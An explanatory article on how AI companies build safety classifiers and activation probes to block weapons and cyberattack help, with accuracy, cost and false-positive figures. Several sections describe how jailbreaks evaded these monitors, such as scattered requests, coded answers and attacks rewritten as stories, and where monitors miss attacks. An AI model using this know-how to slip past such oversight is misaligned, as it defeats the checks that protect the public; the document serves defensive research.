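Anthropic's 2025 design used an input classifier, which read only what went into the model, and an output classifier, which read only the answer. The input classifier could run before the model began to write. Checking the output was harder because chat products show users an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier that ran only on the finished answer would be too late to keep users from seeing it.

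The output classifier therefore produces a new score after every token. The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the text so far. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

Training a classifier to do this is awkward because each example has only one label, which covers the whole text. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same three sentences. Sharma and colleagues compared the estimate after every token with the label for the full text and added up the errors:

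L = λLₙ + Σₜ E(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the classifier's estimate after token t, and E is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. Lₙ is the error in predicting the next token. It is weighted by λ and is meant to stop the classifier from fitting the training examples too narrowly.

In use, a single high score ends the answer for good, so what counts is the highest score so far. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the scores after four sentences would be 0.05, 0.10, 0.75 and 0.30. The answer stops after the third sentence, even though the fourth would have made it look harmless again. Training should reflect this, but if it used only the highest score, it would correct the classifier at just one token in each text, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues' solution was to change the estimate gradually during training:

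pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The raw score at token t is sₜ. At first ω is 0, so the classifier learns from every token separately. ω then rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. After that, only the highest score matters.

A classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer and still fail to block it if the software around it is slow to act. In tests of an early version, one person seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error caused the system to keep sending up to 128 more tokens.

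### What the 2025 classifiers achieved

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports on two different systems, and its best-known results do not all belong to the same one.

The first was a prototype built to be as hard to jailbreak as possible. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automatic grader counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answer. The testers submitted 113 reports, and none succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for it to be released.

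The second system was meant to be practical. Its constitution covered only chemical weapons, with a much longer list of allowed content, and it used the classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the same model without classifiers, or about 19 more refused conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users.

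Sharma and colleagues tested this system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and with the classifiers it blocked over 95%. This is strong evidence that the classifiers had learned more than a list of known tricks, but weaker evidence that the system would resist a determined attacker, who would study its responses and adapt. The people who spent 3,000 hours doing that were attacking the prototype, not this system.

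The low refusal rate also depended on the system's narrow focus on chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase in refusals for chemical weapons alone. Even with the narrow system, refusals rose more noticeably for people who asked about chemistry.

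Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attacks from the prototype's testers against different combinations of guardrails. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many testers had reworded their questions so heavily that even the helpful-only model no longer gave the dangerous answer.

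### Reading the answer beside the request

An output classifier that reads only the answer misses any context the answer relies on from the request. For example, "Yes, but use the second one, and let it cool first" is good advice in reply to a question about cake tins but might be dangerous in reply to one about explosives. Attackers can exploit this by getting a model to answer in terms that make sense only to someone who has read the request. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem and trained their input classifier to block requests to set up a code.

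Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing at Anthropic revealed two kinds of attack that got past the older classifier design. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. In the other, the model disguised its answer.

Such disguises usually make the model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that weakened the model less.

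Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that prompted it. It scores the request first, then scores the answer every few tokens as the model writes, using the whole conversation as context. This also helps against requests scattered in pieces, because the model often has to reassemble them before it can answer, and the result tends to look like the coded messages the classifier has learned to block. The classifier did not need a new kind of training. Anthropic took an ordinary input classifier and kept running it after the answer began.

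Cunningham and colleagues tested the two designs by paying people to attack them. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted a serious failure whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate.

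The comparison is uncertain because there were so few failures. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, so finding only two could easily be luck. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat, although this evidence comes from only a few cases too. Four attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack achieved this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

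The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. It used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku to read both requests and answers, whereas the older output classifier was a very small model.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier reads every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Only the larger classifier can block an answer.

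The two stages need different thresholds because their mistakes have different consequences. The second stage can clear a harmless conversation that the first stage flags, without the user noticing, but it never reads a dangerous one that the first stage misses. The first threshold should therefore be low. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. At that threshold, it passed about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

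The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

because the first stage reads everything at a third of the price and the second stage reads a tenth of everything at full price. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or about 77%. Halving the share of traffic that reaches the second stage would save only 0.05, while halving the cost of the first stage would save more than three times as much. The obvious next step was therefore to make the first stage cheaper still, and Anthropic's final version replaced it with an activation probe.

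The cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, but much of this came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated second-stage classifier would have reduced computation by a factor of 3 on its own, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 expected from the simple calculation.

| Design | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Cost of classifiers (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
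|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |

The cascade was thus about as hard to defeat as the single exchange classifier, and used less than a fifth of the computation. Its five failures are also somewhat better evidence that it improved on the older design, which would have failed about eleven times in that many queries at its own rate. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic had changed the questions and the payment system by the time it tested the cascade.

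None of the paid testers found an attack that made the cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure counts in the table therefore reflect attacks by one group of testers, working for the rewards on offer. They are useful for comparing designs but don't show that any design would stop the most skilled attackers.

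### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also puts a fast classifier in front of a slow one, but its fast classifier only identifies the topic, and the slow one judges the danger. OpenAI used this design on GPT-5.3-Codex and was using a version of it for Astra in September 2026. The Astra version covered biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and its second classifier was a reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, that sorted answers into categories of threat.

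Identifying a conversation's topic is easier than judging whether it is dangerous. The first tier doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus from a terrorist's, since both are about biology. But it has to pass many harmless conversations to the second tier. A virologist's conversations might go there all day, whereas Anthropic's first stage is meant to let most of them through. A topic filter may also miss a biology question that is disguised well enough to look like something else. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and escalating a message if any of them flags it.

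The second tier enforces stricter limits than those OpenAI trains into the model. For ordinary users, it also restricts some dual-use help the model might otherwise give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or searching for software flaws on a large scale. Sorting answers into categories lets OpenAI relax some of these restrictions for people with trusted access and still block the most dangerous help for everyone.

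OpenAI sometimes begins showing an answer before reaching a final verdict on its safety. For higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern in the model's activations pauses the answer while a separate check examines the text. If the text is harmless, the answer resumes. A false alarm at this point only delays the answer, whereas in Anthropic's 2025 design it cut off the rest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much dangerous material the two tiers catch together. OpenAI tested them on difficult cases that experts had checked, some from real traffic and some artificial.

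| Share of high-risk cases caught | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Checking answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, so they presumably count a case as caught if the monitor flagged either one. If so, using both checks in biology halves the share of missed cases, from about 10% to 5%, but in cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers barely helps, and the monitor still misses almost one case in five. If the two cybersecurity checks failed independently, they would together miss only about 5%. They seem to miss mostly the same cases, perhaps because ordinary security work and an attack look similar in both the request and the answer.

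These figures leave out false positives, so they aren't enough to judge whether OpenAI's design is better than Anthropic's. The two companies also used different test cases, and OpenAI measured the share of dangerous cases caught, while Cunningham and colleagues counted successful attacks per query.

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, and the results show more directly what OpenAI's classifiers add. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version with the biology classifiers switched off, which rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading screening. Earlier models had refused such requests even without classifiers, so something had gone wrong with the new model's own refusals. Every version with the full set of guardrails still refused. The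 classifiers hid the fault, which SecureBio could find only because OpenAI had let it test the model without them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all the requests by itself.

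## Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

A classifier that reads text has to process the whole conversation itself, even though the guarded model has just done the same. An activation probe avoids most of this repeated work by reading the guarded model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway to write its answer. The probe is a very small classifier that scores each token for danger. In the simplest design, it adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads.

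Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes could spot potentially harmful conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly one-millionth of the computation.

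Probes may also detect things that a text classifier misses, such as the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found during some successful jailbreaks. But a probe can't detect harmfulness that the guarded model doesn't represent internally. For example, a probe would have had little to detect in the small models that Ifebi and colleagues tested in Yoruba and Zulu.

### How a linear probe scores a token

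The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The expression w · x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. Training determines the values of w and b.

The total, w · x + b, is a raw score that can be any number. The function σ turns it into an estimated probability p that the exchange is harmful:

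σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. Suppose a model had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1.5, 0.5 and −2, with b = −1. The raw score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, and p would be about 0.62.

The vector w is a direction in the model's activation space, like the refusal direction, and the probe measures how far each token's activations extend along it. Training adjusts w to separate the labelled examples as well as possible.

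### Averaging out a single spike

A probe scores every token, and one score above the threshold can be enough to stop an answer, so even rare errors can block many harmless answers. If one in every 10,000 harmless tokens wrongly scored above the threshold, about 18% of harmless 2,000-token answers would contain at least one such token.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the raw scores of neighbouring tokens. The invented scores below show the effect of averaging over four tokens, with a threshold of 2.

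| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer, raw score | −3 | −2 | −3 | 5 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Harmless answer, average | | | | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Harmful answer, raw score | −3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmful answer, average | | | | −0.25 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The harmless answer has one spike, at the fourth token. A system using raw scores would have stopped the answer there, but the average never rises above −0.5. In the harmful answer, the scores stay high, so the average passes the threshold too, though at the sixth token instead of the fourth. Averaging therefore reduces false alarms but causes a short delay in detecting harmful answers.

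Anthropic's probe averages its scores over a window of 16 tokens during training. Shorter and longer windows both let more attacks through. Once the probe is in use, it instead keeps a running average, mixing each new score with the previous average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

### Giving suspicious tokens more weight

The second refinement concerns training. As with Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, each example has only one label, but every token needs a score. If training counted every token equally, a harmful and a harmless answer with the same opening would push the probe towards scoring that opening 0.5, even though nothing in it is dangerous.

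Sharma and colleagues had handled this by gradually shifting the training towards the highest score so far. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight that depends on how suspicious the probe already finds it:

L = Σₜ aₜ E(y, pₜ)

aₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

L is the total error that training is meant to reduce, and zₜ is the averaged raw score at token t. As before, pₜ is the matching probability, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and E is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The weight aₜ grows quickly with zₜ, and the weights in each exchange add up to 1. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. At that setting, averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3 would get weights of about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%.

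In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, provided that its scores rise when the danger appears. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the highest score, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm. On recorded attacks, averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. The combination also outperformed Sharma and colleagues' method.

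### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 earlier red-teaming exchanges, all from testers whose attacks weren't used in training. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. The full probe did better than the small text classifier in the first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade and almost as well as the larger one in the second stage. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

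The probe and the text classifiers also tended to miss different attacks. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only a little, because their mistakes were more similar. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that probes worked well as the first stage of a cascade, though it had not yet tested them against attackers who adapt.

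The production system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe in both stages. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the system blocks any answer with a final score above 1. If the text classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer continues. If the text classifier gives 1, the final score is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55, and the system blocks the answer. The probe therefore contributes to the final decision, unlike the first stage of the earlier cascade.

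Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated would have ended in a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 design, but a fairer comparison is probably with their own rebuilt version of that design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic.

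The system used 3.5% as much computation as the older design, nearly all of it for the text classifier. If the older design uses 100 units of computation, running the new text classifier on all traffic would use about 50. Running it on 5.5% of traffic should use about 2.75, close to the measured 3.5.

Paid testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

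One failure is too few to show that this system is harder to defeat than its predecessors. The same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7 failures at the text cascade's rate, and fewer than four even at the older design's rate. The evidence that the system uses less computation is much stronger. In the table, the production system also refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the text cascade did, perhaps because the probe raised false alarms on science questions.

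| Design | Model it guarded | Serious failures per 100,000 queries | Cost of classifiers (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

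### Finding one request in a million tokens

In the same month, January 2026, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the activity of one layer in the middle of the model and classified only the user's input, not the model's answer.

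Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, enough for several large collections of code. Training probes on inputs this long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones. They made the long attacks by putting a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of these attacks, because many harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones in the average. For example, if 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and 900,000 harmless tokens each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight in the average, missed 88%.

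Kramár and colleagues' remedy, called MultiMax, replaces the average with the highest score:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ stands for the activations at token j after a small neural network has transformed them. Each vₕ is a learned direction that responds to a different pattern. The probe takes each direction's highest score across all tokens in the input and adds these scores together. Harmless text therefore no longer dilutes the signal, however much of it there is.

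But taking the highest score brings back the problem of stray spikes, because one could occur at any of a million tokens. The MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs. For most of their later tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise similar to Anthropic's averaging. This probe takes a weighted average within each run of 10 tokens and then uses the highest of those averages.

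| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0.0% | 43% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 45% |
| Highest 10-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 21% |

Google DeepMind also searched for better designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an ordinary attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at one similar to MultiMax without being given that design. The best design it found was about as accurate as the researchers' own.

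### Asking a larger model only when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A larger model decides only the cases in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, the system would accept a request that scored 0.05, flag one that scored 0.97, and send one that scored 0.6 to the larger model.

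This differs from Anthropic's system, where a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google DeepMind's version saves computation by skipping the second check in the clearest cases, but this leaves the probe's high-confidence errors uncorrected.

The results depend on how one weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare, and gave less weight to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. By this measure, using the probe and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases produced fewer errors than using either alone. They also report that a cascade can do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, though, and many of the designs they compared could easily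 rank differently in another test.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that these improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. The last column of the table shows that the preferred probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash did. The probe's success on long inputs did not carry over to these attacks, because finding a plain request hidden in a large amount of code is a different problem from recognising one that is expressed differently.

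Google nevertheless used the findings when it added probes against cyberattacks to its public Gemini products. A probe that skilled attackers can evade may still stop many who are less skilled, and it uses so little computation that it can run alongside other guardrails without replacing any of them.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. They monitor the Sol and Terra models in sensitive fields and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI reported that Sol's cybersecurity guardrails blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This figure covers all the guardrails, which OpenAI had also made more cautious, so it does not show how much the activation classifiers contributed. OpenAI then built on the same system for Astra.

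### Labelling the harmful part of a session

When a model works as an agent, one session can contain a harmful request, a refusal and then hours of ordinary work. A probe trained with one label per session may learn to flag the whole session, including the refusal. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

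The researchers divided about 52,000 training sessions into more than a million labelled segments, each covering a distinct request, action or explanation. A language model labelled the segments by answering a series of questions about Reflection AI's cybersecurity policy. If its answers led to different verdicts, the segment stayed unlabelled. The researchers generated many of the sessions with an automated attacker and took the rest from real use and outside suppliers.

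The probe also has a simple memory, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each token. This lets the current score depend on something that happened thousands of tokens earlier without rereading the session. The entire probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters.

Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set, a collection of examples kept aside for tuning. On a separate test set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful segments and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model from Moonshot, had a threshold with the same 5% target and detected 72.7% of the harmful segments when it received the policy and rated each segment with its preceding context.

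In one session, a user asked an agent to destroy a company's billing records, describing the task as a routine clean-up. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

The comparison favours the probe in some ways. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that was given only instructions, whereas the probe was trained on a million examples. The process that labelled those examples also labelled the test set, so the probe had been trained to match the kind of labels used to score it. Alfano and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned on the same examples. On a different test, which used single requests instead of long sessions, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

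The 5% rate, which would be unpopular in everyday use, came from harmless sessions that Alfano and colleagues had chosen for their difficulty. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same setting and 0.09% at a stricter one. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% at the looser setting, although it judged whole sessions instead of checking each token.

The researchers also replayed successful attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from Gray Swan, an AI security company. With the probe, the estimated share of attempts that succeeded without detection fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour the attacks covered, 77 had at least one successful attack before the probe was added, and 16 had at least one that the probe missed. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so one that did might find more ways past it.

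The tests also measured how much the "nearly free" probe slowed the system. Reflection AI ran Beam on four graphics processors and released each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. With 64 people using the system at once, running the probe on a processor the model was also using reduced text output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor, at extra expense, cut the loss in output to 0.6%.

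### Predicting how good the next probe will be

A text classifier can guard a new model without any changes, but a probe depends on the activations of one model. Each new model therefore needs a new probe, and until recently a company had to train several to find out how well they would work. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for a way to predict this. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples.

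They measured error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an error of 0, and guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls as a power law in the size of the model:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error for a model with one billion, and α sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. Wu and Wei first fitted the law to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with probes that judged whether factual statements were true. They found A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Since 2^(−0.22) is about 0.86, doubling a model's size reduces the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). In the other four model families, each doubling reduced the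 error by between 7% and 24%.

The same form of law, with different constants, fitted five other tasks, including recognising harmful requests and spotting them inside jailbreaks. Larger models presumably represent these distinctions more clearly, so a probe can detect them more easily.

A second law adds the number of labelled examples, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction on the right is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N), the lowest error possible for a model of that size. The constant B, which was 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth task, sets how quickly this happens. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14 for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 0.08 for one with 72 billion.

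Probes on larger models need fewer labels. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to bring its error halfway from chance level to the lowest it could reach, while a probe on the largest needed about 240. This matters for dangers such as biological weapons, where few experts are available to label examples reliably.

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to a family's smaller models and predicting the error for the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The laws could also help choose a probe design. For Qwen2.5-32B, they predicted that a probe that read every token and layer would become better than a simple probe on the last token at 9,300 labels. The measured crossover was at 9,100.

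A company would still have to test its probe before relying on it. AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, but a public product needs one that almost never flags a harmless request. Two probes with the same AUROC can miss very different numbers of attacks when each is set to flag one harmless query in 2,000. Wu and Wei also used fixed test examples, so their laws predict how the error changes with size and labels, but not how long a probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

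## Where the line is drawn, and who is wrongly blocked

A safety classifier's threshold determines how many harmless requests a company blocks for each dangerous one it stops. This number can be large even when the classifier is accurate, because dangerous requests are rare.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates. All the numbers are invented.

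| False-positive rate | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, more than 99 in every 100 blocks affect someone who asked for nothing dangerous. At 0.05%, about five in six still do. A single block is therefore weak evidence that a user meant harm.

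The number of dangerous requests caught is 95 throughout the table. Suppose instead that a lower threshold raised that number to 99 and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. The company would stop four more dangerous requests and block about 9,500 more harmless ones, or nearly 2,400 for each additional dangerous request stopped.

Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm done by answering a dangerous request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

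p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C / (C + H). If H is 1,000 times as large as C, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. That includes requests that are 99.8% likely to be harmless. Nobody can put a precise value on H for a biological weapon, but it is clearly enormous, so a company may reasonably block many requests that it believes are innocent.

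False alarms also affect some users more than others. If all 500 false alarms in the first row came from 20,000 requests about computer security, the classifier would wrongly block 2.5% of those requests. A security analyst who made 40 such requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once a day, while most other users never would be.

### The safety margin and four kinds of request

The safety margin is the probably harmless requests that a company blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier is likely to produce answers to requests in the margin, which are probably harmless, rather than to dangerous ones.

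Some false positives are therefore deliberate. Others are mistakes, where the classifier blocks something the company meant to allow. A user can't tell which has happened. The company can correct mistakes with better training data, but it can narrow the margin only if the classifier gets better at telling borderline requests apart or the company accepts more risk.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table gives its rules for Fable 5 as of July 2026, after the model's return. Penetration testing, in the second row, means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

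| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to check users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
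| Benign | Debugging; repairing known flaws; analysing logs after an attack | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. For example, a security team may test whether an intruder could copy data out of the company without setting off an alarm. Anthropic still prohibits help with these techniques because it judges that they benefit attackers far more than defenders, or that the possible harm is too great.

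In the high-risk category, the same work may be legal or criminal depending on who does it and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A classifier can't verify either fact from the text.

The classifiers don't always match Anthropic's intended categories. For example, Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but in October 2026 it warned users of its general models that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. It advised professionals who ran into this to apply for special access.

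### Flaws that other models can also find

Requests to look for flaws in code are the hardest to classify. Under the July rules, the category depends on how easily other models can find the flaw. But nobody knows before the search what the model will find, and a low-risk request and a high-risk one may have identical wording.

Even a classifier that reads the answer has to estimate whether other models would have found the same flaw, and the correct estimate changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

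Anthropic had good reasons for wanting to allow the easier searches. Refusing to find a flaw that several other models can find barely slows an attacker, but it does stop a defender from repairing the flaw. In the formula above, H is small while C stays the same. Security researchers have also long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. The main counterargument is that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports or by working backwards from the repair. Anthropic therefore allowed some searches but blocked the automatic writing of exploits.

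The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June is a useful test of these rules. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. By that standard, the researchers had obtained low-risk help that only the safety margin would have blocked. But Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and exploit development is on the high-risk list.

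Every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic treated the episode as minor. That is a sensible judgement about uplift, but the list and the uplift test led to different conclusions about the same code. Anthropic could resolve the conflict only by running the task on at least eight other models, which a classifier can't do while a user waits. The classifier that Anthropic then added to block the technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

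Anthropic changed its restrictions on cybersecurity work in September 2026. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model may search for software flaws, but the guardrails still reroute penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled software. Companies usually sell programs in compiled form, without the readable source code, so an attacker is more likely than a defender to have only the compiled version.

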